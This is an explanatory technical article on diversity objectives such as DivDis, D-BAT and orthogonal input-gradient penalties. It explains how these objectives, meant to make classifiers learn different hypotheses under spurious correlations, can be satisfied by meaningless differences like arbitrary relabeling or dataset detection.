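# Diversity objectives satisfied by meaningless differences between hypotheses

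## Why train classifiers to disagree, and what counts as a meaningful difference

A diversity objective is a term in a training loss (the number that training drives down) that rewards several classifiers for differing from one another while they learn from the same labeled data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain the purpose with photographs of cows and camels. Every cow in the labeled set stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, so a classifier could get every label right by using only the animal or only the ground. Two classifiers that differ in this way would disagree only on photographs such as a cow in the desert, which the labeled set doesn't contain.

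Each of the two classifiers is a hypothesis, meaning a function from inputs to labels that fits the labeled training data. Underspecification means that several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but predict differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a whole training pipeline, which is underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training distribution. Setting aside a random tenth of the cow and camel photographs for testing doesn't distinguish the two classifiers, because the cows in that tenth also stand on grass and both classifiers do well.

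A spurious correlation links the label to a property unrelated to the intended task. It is complete when that property matches the label on every training example, as in the extreme case of cows and grass. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measure this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* with a spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the unintended and intended hypotheses give the same label. A ratio of 1 is a complete spurious correlation. With two classes, 0.5 means the unintended property carries no information about the label, and 0 means it always indicates the wrong label.

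At 0.95, the training set still has a few cows on sand, which a method can find and give more weight, but at 1 it has no such exceptions. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most work on spurious correlations has relied on these labeled exceptions. Real datasets often fall between 0.95 and 1. In one chest X-ray collection that Lee and colleagues cite, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier that detects drains scores well on that collection but does worse on the untreated patients the diagnosis is meant for.

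### Why an ordinary ensemble repeats itself

Training many networks from different random starting weights, in the hope that a few will learn to recognize the animal, usually fails because of simplicity bias. Trained networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore others.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined the "easiest" feature as the one for which a decision boundary needs the fewest linear pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They built images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half across the images, which cut its link to the label. On a score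 where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking, four standard image networks fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were shuffled but stayed at 1.00 when the vehicles were, so they were relying on the digits. The vehicles were also learnable, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on that half by itself. On synthetic data, networks relied on a single simple feature and made no use of 249 complex ones.

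Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, ran this test on ensembles. Each image was a collage of four blocks from four datasets, and each block predicted the label. They trained 32 ordinary models per experiment, with several common regularizers, and repeated each experiment five times. Every model used only the digit block, so all 32 had learned the same hypothesis. None beat chance on test images in which only one of the other blocks still predicted the label.

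*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the effect for one small case, a two-layer network whose intended label depends on whether two input coordinates differ. A third coordinate, the shortcut, matches the label on nearly every example. Stochastic gradient descent (the standard training procedure) learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and the shortcut's growth then suppresses the intended feature. As the input dimension grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut holds and to 0 on examples where it fails. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the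 intended rule alongside the shortcut.

Most of this evidence comes from data that researchers assembled so that one feature would be much simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" had no general and rigorous definition, so the demonstrations used images whose parts are easy to tell apart. Results on less tidy data are more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks identical except for their random seed can learn different shortcuts. This is compatible with the finding of 32 copies of one hypothesis if networks learn features of similar difficulty by chance but always learn a feature that is much easier than the rest. That explanation also fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary ensembles gain by pooling several simple but noisy features, such as color and texture, and still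 miss complex ones such as shape.

Larger models may also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on datasets with varying shares of images that contain spurious correlations. As that share grew, accuracy on images with unseen spurious correlations rose, while accuracy on ordinary images fell. The paper gives shortcut use as a possible explanation, though the trade-off could have other causes.

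### Find several hypotheses, then choose

If random restarts don't produce different hypotheses, the loss has to reward difference directly. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains several heads, which are classifiers that share a feature extractor, and each head represents one hypothesis. Every head must fit the labels, and the diversity objective rewards the heads for differing. In both DivDis and D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues present in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), that reward depends on predictions for unlabeled target data, usually drawn from the distribution where the model will be used. Teney and colleagues instead compare input gradients, the derivatives that show which small changes to an input affect each model's output.

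The second stage picks a head. A person can label a few target images, preferably the ones on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that classifies them correctly. They can also look at heat maps of the image regions that drive each head and judge which regions are relevant to the task. In the cow and camel example, one labeled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose the right head. On benchmarks with complete spurious correlations, DivDis with four target labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

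Teney and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind cannot determine whether "bird" means a bird's shape or the blue sky behind it, and that no choice of architecture or regularizer can do so on its own. That information has to come from outside the training set. Most methods require it during training, for instance as labeled data from several environments. The two-stage plan uses it only once a few candidates remain, when a small amount helps a lot.

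The drawback, as Benoit and colleagues observe, is that even careful choosing cannot recover the intended hypothesis if the first stage did not include it among the heads. In their experiments, they assume a perfect chooser and study only what the first stage finds. Pagliardini and colleagues can instead skip the choice by averaging the models and treating their disagreement on an input as a sign of uncertainty.

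Researchers on concept extrapolation want to use the same methods for a broader purpose. *Concept Extrapolation*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, describes the skill as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. An AI system with this skill should detect that its training labels fit more than one concept, instead of settling on the easiest without any sign that others fit too. Daniels and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only during training.

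In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman give a small demonstration based on an old and probably invented story about a military tank detector. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forest on dark days. An image classifier fine-tuned on these pictures separated the training set perfectly but failed on new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. A person could see how the classifiers differed from just two pictures, the one that the first classifier most strongly classified as a tank and the second as forest, and the one for which the classifications were most strongly reversed. The post does not describe the algorithm, so it illustrates the goal but is not much of a test.

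### What counts as a meaningful difference

The plan needs heads that use different concepts, but no loss measures whether they do. A loss can compare the heads' outputs, gradients or weights. These normally differ when the heads use different concepts, but they can also differ for other reasons, and training produces whichever difference lowers the loss most easily.

Lee and colleagues give an extreme example that pairs any two-class classifier with a function that outputs the opposite label on every target input. Both rely on the same input features, so the second function doesn't capture a second concept. With the cows and camels, it would label animals correctly on the training photographs and then label every cow a camel on the new ones. The amount of disagreement doesn't distinguish this pair from a meaningful one. If every new photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, a head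 that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by ground also disagree on every photograph, but because they use different features.

A difference between two heads is meaningful when their predictions differ because they track different properties that vary in natural data and that a person could name. Any other difference that satisfies the diversity objective is meaningless. Daniels and colleagues draw a similar distinction between hypotheses that are "naturally" diverse and heads that "artificially" disagree on inputs where the candidate concepts still coincide, such as another cow on grass.

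A hypothesis can differ meaningfully from another and still be incorrect. The head that tracks the ground is wrong about animals, but its difference from the animal head is useful in the second stage, because one photograph of a cow on sand eliminates the ground head. A head that differs meaninglessly takes a place that the intended hypothesis might have filled, and a person comparing the photographs on which the heads disagree finds no pattern they can recognize.

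Meaningless differences can arise in several ways, the simplest of which is arbitrary relabeling. A flexible enough network can fit the training photographs and still give the unlabeled ones whatever labels the objective rewards. With two classes, there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to label a hundred photographs, and almost none of them follow any property of the animals or the ground.

A head can also detect which dataset an input came from. If the unlabeled photographs come from a different camera or website, the head can use small traces of that origin to apply one rule to photographs from the old source and the reversed rule to those from the new one. The cow-to-camel function above must either do something like this or memorize the individual photographs.

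Objectives that compare gradients can also be satisfied by meaningless differences, in directions along which natural data doesn't vary. Suppose that one corner pixel is black in every photograph. Two heads can respond to that pixel in opposite ways, so that their gradients differ, and still make the same predictions on every photograph. Real images rarely have a pixel like that, but they occupy only a small, lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold, and most directions lead out of it.

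Adversarial features are harder to dismiss. These patterns predict the label, but a change too small for people to notice can alter them. They vary in natural data, and heads that rely on different ones can differ consistently on new inputs. However, people have no name for these features, and a person shown the photographs on which the heads disagree would see no reason for the disagreement.

Differences in texture are hard to dismiss as meaningless, because people can name texture. Pagliardini and colleagues even use it to show diversity working as intended, with one model that relies on texture pushing a second toward shape. But two heads can also separate cows from camels by two different patches of hide, and the objective then treats them as different hypotheses about what a cow is. Even then, texture can be informative. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes a texture-biased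 model and a shape-biased model that learned from each other's predictions on unlabeled images. The texture-biased model relied on a spurious correlation but still learned valid features that improved the shape-biased model.

Whether a difference in texture is meaningless depends on the question behind the labels. A fair test is whether someone could have meant that property by the label. Someone who labels a photograph "cow" does not mean a patch of short brown hair. A pathologist who labels a tissue slide "tumor" may well mean something close to texture, the grain and crowding of the cells, and the outline of the sample is then incidental. Traces of the camera would be the right property to use if the task were to identify which camera took the picture. The black corner pixel fails this test because no question about real photographs depends on it.

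## Disagreement on unlabeled data and the labelings that satisfy it

DivDis and D-BAT both compare heads by their predictions on a fixed set of unlabeled inputs, so they treat each hypothesis as a list of labels. For a hundred photographs, the list might begin "cow, camel, camel", and any two functions that produce the same list receive the same reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage because finite lists of predictions are much easier to compare than functions, of which there are infinitely many. The drawback is that a list doesn't show how the head produced it, so a list that matches the animals in the photographs can earn the same reward as a list with no pattern.

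### The DivDis loss

DivDis rewards heads for being statistically independent, which means that knowing head 1's label for a photograph doesn't help anyone guess head 2's. Training drives down the mutual information between the heads, a measure of how far they are from independence:

I = Σ P(a, b) · log [ P(a, b) / ( P<sub>1</sub>(a) · P<sub>2</sub>(b) ) ]

With two classes, the sum runs over the four combinations of a label a from head 1 and a label b from head 2. P(a, b) is the share of unlabeled photographs that receive that combination, P<sub>1</sub>(a) is the share that head 1 labels a, and P<sub>2</sub>(b) is the share that head 2 labels b. If the heads are independent, P(a, b) equals P<sub>1</sub>(a)P<sub>2</sub>(b) for every combination, so every logarithm is zero and I is zero. Since heads output probabilities instead of definite labels, the code Lee and colleagues provide estimates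 P(a, b) by multiplying the two heads' probabilities on each photograph and averaging the products over a batch.

A head could also reach zero by calling every unlabeled photograph a cow, because a constant is independent of everything. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add an optional label-balance term. It measures how far a head's overall label shares on the unlabeled data are from a chosen target, such as the shares in the training set. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.) The whole loss is then

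Σ training loss of each head + λ<sub>1</sub> · Σ I for each pair of heads + λ<sub>2</sub> · Σ label-balance term of each head

The training loss is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> were both 10 in many experiments, although λ<sub>2</sub> was zero in some runs.

In each training step, DivDis passes a batch of labeled photographs and a batch of unlabeled ones through the shared feature extractor and every head. The labeled batch gives the cross-entropy, and the unlabeled batch gives the other two terms. A single gradient step on the weighted sum updates all the weights, including the extractor's, so training can build new features just to make the heads differ. A step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. On a small two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues saw the cross-entropy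 fall first, with both heads close to the ordinary solution. The mutual information fell later, and the heads diverged.

### The D-BAT loss

D-BAT trains separate networks instead of heads on a shared extractor, but each network still stands for one hypothesis, so "head" can cover both. Its loss penalizes agreement on each unlabeled input by itself. If p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of "cow" from heads 1 and 2, the loss on one photograph is

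A = −log [ p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub> ]

The bracket is the probability that the heads give different labels if each draws its label at random from its own probabilities. If head 1 gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and head 2 gives it 0.1, the bracket is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If both heads give it 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.71.

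As p<sub>1</sub> approaches 1, the loss approaches −log(1 − p<sub>2</sub>), which is the cross-entropy for training head 2 to predict "camel". So wherever head 1 is confident, D-BAT in effect trains head 2 on the opposite of head 1's labels. With more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues treat the class that one of the models predicts as one label and combine all other classes into a second label.

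Pagliardini and colleagues train head 1 in the ordinary way and then freeze it. Each training step for head 2 uses one labeled photograph and one unlabeled one. The loss is head 2's cross-entropy on the labeled photograph plus α times A on the unlabeled one, where α is a weight, and the step updates only head 2. They had some success training both heads at once, but found it unstable. Joint training could also lose the simplest hypothesis, which is sometimes the right one.

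Suppose that head 1 has learned the ground and the unlabeled photograph shows a cow on sand. Head 1 gives "cow" 0.1. If head 2 does the same, the loss is 1.71 and the gradient raises head 2's probability of "cow". Giving more weight to the animal would achieve this, but so would giving more weight to anything else that sets this photograph apart from the training photographs of camels. If the photograph shows a cow on grass, the gradient pushes head 2 toward "camel", which is wrong by the animal and by the ground. (ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, has a loss meant to let heads agree on such photographs.)

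### Opposite, independent and undecided heads

Suppose head 1 gives four unlabeled photographs probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for "cow". The table compares the two objectives by listing their losses for five versions of head 2, with a label-balance target of half cows and half camels.

| Head 2's probabilities of "cow" | Relation to head 1 | Average D-BAT loss | Mutual information | Label-balance term |
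|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | copy | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | exact opposite | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | agrees on half | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | always "cow" | 0.96 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | undecided | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The exact opposite of head 1's labeling has the lowest D-BAT loss of the five. Under DivDis it scores as badly as a copy, because reversing head 1's label gives head 2's. Lee and colleagues chose independence to rule out this opposite, which they call a classifier's "adversary".

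The two losses therefore suit different unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues prove for a two-dimensional example, and find on image collages, that the D-BAT loss works best when the two concepts conflict on every unlabeled input, while the DivDis loss works best when they conflict on half. Pagliardini and colleagues object to mutual information because it assigns no diversity to the correct pair of heads when the concepts conflict on every input.

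A head that fits the training labels and outputs 0.5 on every unlabeled photograph incurs no penalty from the mutual information or label balance terms of the DivDis loss, even though it offers no second hypothesis to choose. The D-BAT loss does penalize this indecision when head 1 is confident, because outputting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and clearly reversing head 1's prediction gives a lower one.

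### How many labelings are independent

Ruling out exact opposites still leaves an enormous number of arbitrary labelings. Suppose there are 100 unlabeled photographs, and head 1 calls 50 of them cows and 50 camels. Head 2 calls 25 photographs in each half cows and the other 25 camels. Each of the four combinations of labels then covers a quarter of the photographs, so the mutual information is zero. Head 2 also calls 50 photographs cows in total, so it incurs no label-balance penalty if the target is half and half.

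There are about 1.26 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways to pick 25 photographs out of 50. Picking separately in each half gives head 2 about 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> labelings with zero mutual information, or roughly one in 79 of the possible labelings of the hundred photographs.

Most other labelings also bring the mutual information close to zero. If head 2 labels each photograph by tossing a coin, the mutual information averages about 0.005. It would be 0.69 if head 2 copied head 1 and the labels were definite, so coin tosses achieve more than 99% of the possible reduction.

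Very few of these labelings are close to the intended one. Suppose that head 1 tracks the ground and that cows and camels are equally common on grass and on sand. Labeling by animal is then one of the 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> solutions, and only about one solution in 15,000 matches the animal labels on 70 or more of the hundred photographs. The diversity objective does not favor labeling by animal over any other solution, so if a head learns it, something else must be the cause, such as which features the network learns easily.

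D-BAT has a much narrower optimum. Once head 1 is fixed and confident, only reversing its label on every unlabeled photograph minimizes the loss. If head 1 predicts from the ground and every unlabeled photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the reversed labels identify every animal correctly. But a network can produce these labels with a rule that has nothing to do with animals and fails on new photographs.

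Flexible networks also weaken the theory behind D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some hypothesis is correct on both the training data and the target data. Head 1's error on the target data then cannot exceed its disagreement with the most different hypothesis that fits the training data. Head 2 is meant to be that hypothesis, so their disagreement estimates the worst-case error. This reasoning is valid, but if the network can fit any labeling, some hypothesis always fits the training photographs and reverses head 1's label on every unlabeled one. The bound is then 100% whatever the photographs show, so it provides no information about head 1's actual error.

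### Telling the two datasets apart

The dataset detector described earlier can produce the full reversal. Let d(x) be 0 if photograph x looks like the training set and 1 if it looks like the unlabeled set. Head 2 can then follow this rule:

- if d(x) = 0, give the same label as head 1;
- if d(x) = 1, give the opposite label.

This head fits every training label that head 1 fits and disagrees with head 1 on every unlabeled photograph. It requires no information about cows and camels beyond what head 1 already uses.

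DivDis penalizes the full reversal for its high mutual information, but small changes to the rule avoid this. Head 2 could reverse head 1 only on the brighter half of the unlabeled photographs, as long as brightness is unrelated to head 1's labels. It could also copy head 1 on training-like photographs and output 0.5 on the rest, which requires only the detector.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature, but in a setting that rules out a detector. Their inputs consist of two binary features, which can stand for the ground and the animal. The two always match in the training data and never match in the unlabeled data. Head 1 uses the ground. To fit the training labels and reverse head 1 on the unlabeled data, head 2 must give the label that the animal indicates, because the inputs have no other features.

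The result no longer holds if we add another binary feature that is 0 for the training camera and 1 for the camera that took the unlabeled photographs. Head 2 can now minimize the loss by using the animal, or by using the ground and reversing its answer whenever the camera feature is 1. These two rules agree on all the data available during training. They differ on a photograph of a cow on sand taken by the training camera, which the animal rule labels "cow" and the other rule labels "camel".

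Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to promote diverse representations when distinguishing the training data from the unlabeled data is easier than learning to use diverse features. They add that a bad choice of unlabeled data can introduce a new shortcut.

Larger networks seem more prone to this. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, the best value of α ranged from 1 to one millionth, and larger networks needed smaller values than a small one. They attribute this partly to capacity, since a large network can more easily overfit the unlabeled data and find shortcuts that let it disagree there without changing how it treats the training data. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the large networks were also run on different datasets from the small one.

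Their experiments on digit-and-vehicle images like those of Shah and colleagues give some further evidence. Ordinary training scored 50.0% on test images where only the vehicle predicted the label. D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabeled images drawn from the test distribution, but 58.0% when the unlabeled images showed frogs, cats and other objects in place of cars and trucks. In a version with clothes instead of vehicles, a similar change lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.0%. These drops would be expected if head 2 sometimes detects the unfamiliar objects instead of learning about the vehicles or clothes. They may also occur because disagreement about frogs gives little guidance on how to separate cars from trucks.

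D-BAT can still improve accuracy when a detector is available. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images for cancer detection whose training and test images come from different hospitals. D-BAT raised test accuracy there from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabeled images from another hospital. The best α was one millionth, the smallest value that Pagliardini and colleagues tried, so the gain doesn't show that strong pressure to disagree is safe when the datasets are easy to tell apart. They suggest that stronger pressure on this dataset could also force head 2 into errors, because head 1 may already be right about many of the unlabeled images.

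The unlabeled photographs can also resemble the training set too closely. If every cow in them stands on grass, the concepts never conflict, and rewarding disagreement can't separate them. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried to do without an unlabeled set by searching near each training point for a small change that made the heads disagree. This worked on a two-dimensional toy problem but not for deep networks on complex inputs such as images, because tiny changes are usually enough to make such networks disagree.

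A dataset detector is useful for some purposes. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabeled data, then tested them on images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, even though none of their classes might apply. Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7, and their accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, close to the ordinary ensembles' 92%. If the goal is to notice unfamiliar inputs, it is enough for the models to agree on familiar images and disagree on others, whether or not any of them has learned a new concept. But someone looking for the intended hypothesis among these models may not find it.

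### A diverse set in which every head is at chance

Even with more heads, diversity alone doesn't guarantee that one of them will learn the animals. Benoit and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2, which states that for k unlabeled inputs with two classes, there are 2k − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and none is correct on more than half. The hypotheses can also fit all the training labels if the network is flexible enough to combine those labels with any labeling of the unlabeled inputs.

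Four photographs show how this works. For each hypothesis, write 1 where it labels a photograph correctly and 0 where it is wrong. The intended hypothesis is 1111. The proposition promises seven others, and these will do:

1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011, 0000

The first six hypotheses are all the ways to be right on exactly two photographs, and 0000 is wrong on all four. With two classes, two hypotheses agree on a photograph if both are right or both are wrong. For example, 1100 and 1010 agree on the first and last photographs, while 1100 and 0011 agree on none. No pair agrees on more than two photographs, and each hypothesis is right on at most two.

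The seven hypotheses above are as diverse on average as seven heads can be. With two labels to choose from, the most even split of seven heads on a photograph is four to three. Six pairs then agree on one label and three on the other, so at least nine of the 21 pairs must agree. The seven hypotheses reach this minimum because they split four to three on every photograph.

The general proof uses a Hadamard matrix, which is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. Take such a matrix with k rows and k columns, and let each column stand for an unlabeled input. The steps are as follows:

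1. Add the negative of every row, which gives 2k rows. A row and its own negative match nowhere, and any other two rows match in exactly half of the columns.
2. Pick one row and reverse the signs in every column where it has −1, so that it becomes +1 throughout. Reversing a whole column changes both rows of any pair, so the number of matches between them stays the same.
3. Read +1 as "correct" and −1 as "wrong". The row of +1s is the intended hypothesis. Remove it.
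4. The remaining 2k − 1 rows match one another in at most half of the columns. They also match the removed row in at most half, so none of them is correct on more than half of the inputs.

In this proof, Benoit and colleagues wrongly assume that the construction exists for every k. Hadamard matrices can have only 1, 2 or a multiple of 4 rows (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). The proposition is false for k = 3. It requires six lists of three binary digits, one for the intended hypothesis and five for the others, with any two lists agreeing in at most one place. The eight possible lists form four pairs that differ only in the last digit, such as 110 and 111. The two lists in a pair agree in two places, so the set can include at most one of them. It therefore has at most four lists, enough for the intended hypothesis and only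 three others.

The gap makes little practical difference. With 99 unlabeled photographs, deleting one column from a 100-column matrix gives 199 hypotheses, more than the 197 guaranteed by the proposition. Each agrees with the truth, and with every other hypothesis, on at most 50 of the 99 photographs, which is slightly more than half instead of exactly half. Matrices are also available at most sizes that matter. According to Egan and colleagues, the smallest multiple of 4 without a known Hadamard matrix is 2,396, and only 95 multiples of 4 up to 10,000 lack a known one. An old construction covers every power of 2.

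Adding even more heads wouldn't help, because a set of labelings of k inputs in which every two agree on at most half the inputs can have at most 2k members. The construction produces 2k − 1, and the only labeling that could be added is the intended hypothesis. Benoit and colleagues extend the result to more classes. If the number of classes q is prime and the number of unlabeled inputs k is a power of q, they obtain qk − 1 hypotheses. Any two of these agree on at most 1/q of the inputs, and none is correct on more than 1/q of them.

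### What trained heads do instead

The proposition shows that these sets of heads exist, so a low diversity loss is no evidence that any head has learned the intended concept. This holds even for two heads, since any two of the 2k − 1 hypotheses form a diverse pair at or below chance. But the proposition does not establish how often gradient descent reaches such a set. Networks learn some labelings much more easily than others, and most of the labelings in the counting argument have no pattern to learn.

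To examine the labelings that trained heads produce, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on a head's labels, starting from different random weights, and measured how often the two networks agreed on other images. They call this the agreement score. The networks should mostly agree if the head's labels follow a pattern that such networks can learn, and agree less if the labels are arbitrary, since there is then little to learn.

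This test used CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes divided into two groups of five. A computer search for labelings that networks learn consistently had found a second labeling, which matched the intended labels on every training image but was unrelated to them on the unlabeled images. The intended labeling had an agreement score of 0.83, while a labeling that was correct on the training images and random elsewhere scored 0.63. The heads from D-BAT scored 0.82 and those from DivDis 0.81, so they had not labeled the images arbitrarily. Yet their accuracy on the intended task was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other network architectures gave similar results.

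Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, gave a larger contrast. Without pretraining, the D-BAT and DivDis heads had agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.91, higher than the 0.84 of the intended labeling. Their accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 25.3% and 28.9%, well below chance. (Pretraining the networks raised this accuracy a great deal but left the agreement scores nearly unchanged.)

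These results suggest that arbitrary relabeling is uncommon, at least for the networks and datasets in the study. They don't show that the heads' differences are meaningful, because networks can consistently learn many patterns that people have no name for. The search that supplied the second CIFAR-10 labeling found many such labelings, all different from the human categories. A dataset detector could also get a high agreement score. If a head reverses its labels whenever a photograph has marks from a certain camera, two new networks trained on those labels can both learn the marks and agree.

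## Orthogonal input gradients and directions absent from natural data

Other diversity objectives compare how each head's output depends on its input, rather than comparing the heads' labels as DivDis and D-BAT do. They don't need unlabeled data, because they compare the heads on the training photographs, where all the heads agree on the label.

### What an input gradient shows

The input gradient of a classifier has one entry for each input value. For a grayscale photograph of 16 × 16 pixels, it has 256 entries, one per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the classifier's score for "cow" changes as its pixel gets brighter. If ∇f(x) is the gradient of classifier f at photograph x, a small change δ to the photograph changes the score by about δ · ∇f(x), the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

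The input gradient of a head that relies on the ground should be largest at the ground pixels, and that of a head that relies on the animal should be largest at the animal pixels. If no pixel matters to both heads, the dot product of their gradients is zero, so the gradients are orthogonal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains the intuition behind the method in this way. If one model's gradient is concentrated on the background, requiring a second model's gradient to be orthogonal to it should push the second gradient toward the foreground. But the dot product can also be zero because positive and negative terms cancel, even when both heads rely heavily on the same pixels.

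### From independence to right angles

*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the objective to train ensembles whose members extrapolate differently. The paper defines f and g as locally independent at x if a small step along ∇g(x), the direction that raises g fastest, leaves f unchanged. A step of size ε along ∇g(x) changes f by about ε ∇f(x) · ∇g(x), which is zero when the gradients are orthogonal.

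They also derive the condition from random noise:

1. Add noise δ to the photograph, drawing each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².
2. If σ is small, the two scores change by about δ · ∇f and δ · ∇g. Both changes are normally distributed, with variances σ²|∇f|² and σ²|∇g|², where |∇f| is the length of the gradient.
3. The noise entries are independent and have equal variance, so the covariance of the two changes is σ² ∇f · ∇g.
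4. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, (∇f · ∇g) / (|∇f||∇g|). This is the cosine of the angle between the gradients.
5. Two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ ln(1 − ρ²), so

I = −½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f, ∇g))

The mutual information is 0 when the gradients are at a right angle, 0.14 when they are 60 degrees apart and 0.83 when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. It grows without limit as they get closer to pointing in the same or opposite directions. DivDis also minimizes mutual information, but it measures how two heads' labels vary together across many photographs, rather than how two scores vary together under tiny random changes to a single photograph.

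For training, Ross and colleagues use the squared cosine, which is smallest in the same place and never exceeds 1. The loss is

Σ training loss of each head + λ · Σ average of cos²(∇f<sub>i</sub>, ∇f<sub>j</sub>) for each pair of heads

where the average runs over the training inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing this requires derivatives of derivatives, and training took about one and a half times as long as for ordinary networks.

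The method worked well on tables of measurements. Ross and colleagues trained on the half of each dataset closest to the average and tested on the other half. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1.0, their ensembles reached 0.96 on two of five datasets, where ordinary ensembles reached 0.87 and 0.92. On the other three datasets, the two kinds of ensemble differed by at most 0.01.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care. Ordinary networks tended to predict a slightly lower risk of death when creatinine was high, which confused clinicians because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. The networks were relying on blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney failure. With the gradient penalty, one head predicted a higher risk when creatinine was high, and the heads relied on roughly separate sets of the other main measurements. This difference between the heads is meaningful because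 the measurements vary from patient to patient and a clinician can name them.

### Squared cosine and dot product

Teney and colleagues penalize the plain dot product, ∇f<sub>i</sub> · ∇f<sub>j</sub>, summed over training points and pairs of heads. They neither divide by the lengths of the gradients nor square the result. A head can therefore lower the penalty by shortening its gradient, which has no effect on a cosine. Opposed gradients give a negative dot product, and so a lower loss than orthogonal ones, while the squared cosine penalizes them as much as identical gradients.

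An objective that rewards opposed gradients can be satisfied by two heads that use the same feature. Let a describe the ground, from −1 for all sand to 1 for all grass, and suppose that every training photograph is at one of these extremes. One head outputs a and another outputs 2a − a³. Both output 1 on grass and −1 on sand, so they fit the training labels equally well. At those two points, the first head's slope is 1 and the second's is 2 − 3a² = −1. Their dot product is −1, which scores better than the 0 for a pair in which one head uses the ground and the other uses the animal. But both heads here use only the ground, and they give the same label for every value of a between −1 and 1. The squared-cosine penalty is 1 for this pair, the same as for two identical heads.

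### Two heads that differ only in a black pixel

The black corner pixel mentioned earlier defeats both penalties. Each input now has three values (a, b, n):

- a is the ground, 1 for grass and −1 for sand;
- b is the animal, 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel;
- n is the brightness of the corner pixel, which is 0 in every natural photograph.

In the training set, a and b are always equal, so either predicts the label. A positive score means "cow". We want one head to compute a and the other to compute b. Their gradients, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are orthogonal, so the squared cosine is zero.

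Now take the heads a + n and a − n. Their gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the dot product is

1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The gradients of a + n and a − n are also orthogonal, but n is 0 in every natural photograph, so both heads output a. For a cow on sand, where a = −1, b = 1 and n = 0, the wanted heads, a and b, output −1 and 1. The heads a + n and a − n both output −1, which means "camel", and neither has learned anything about animals. All four functions have the same outputs on the training set, so they have the same training loss.

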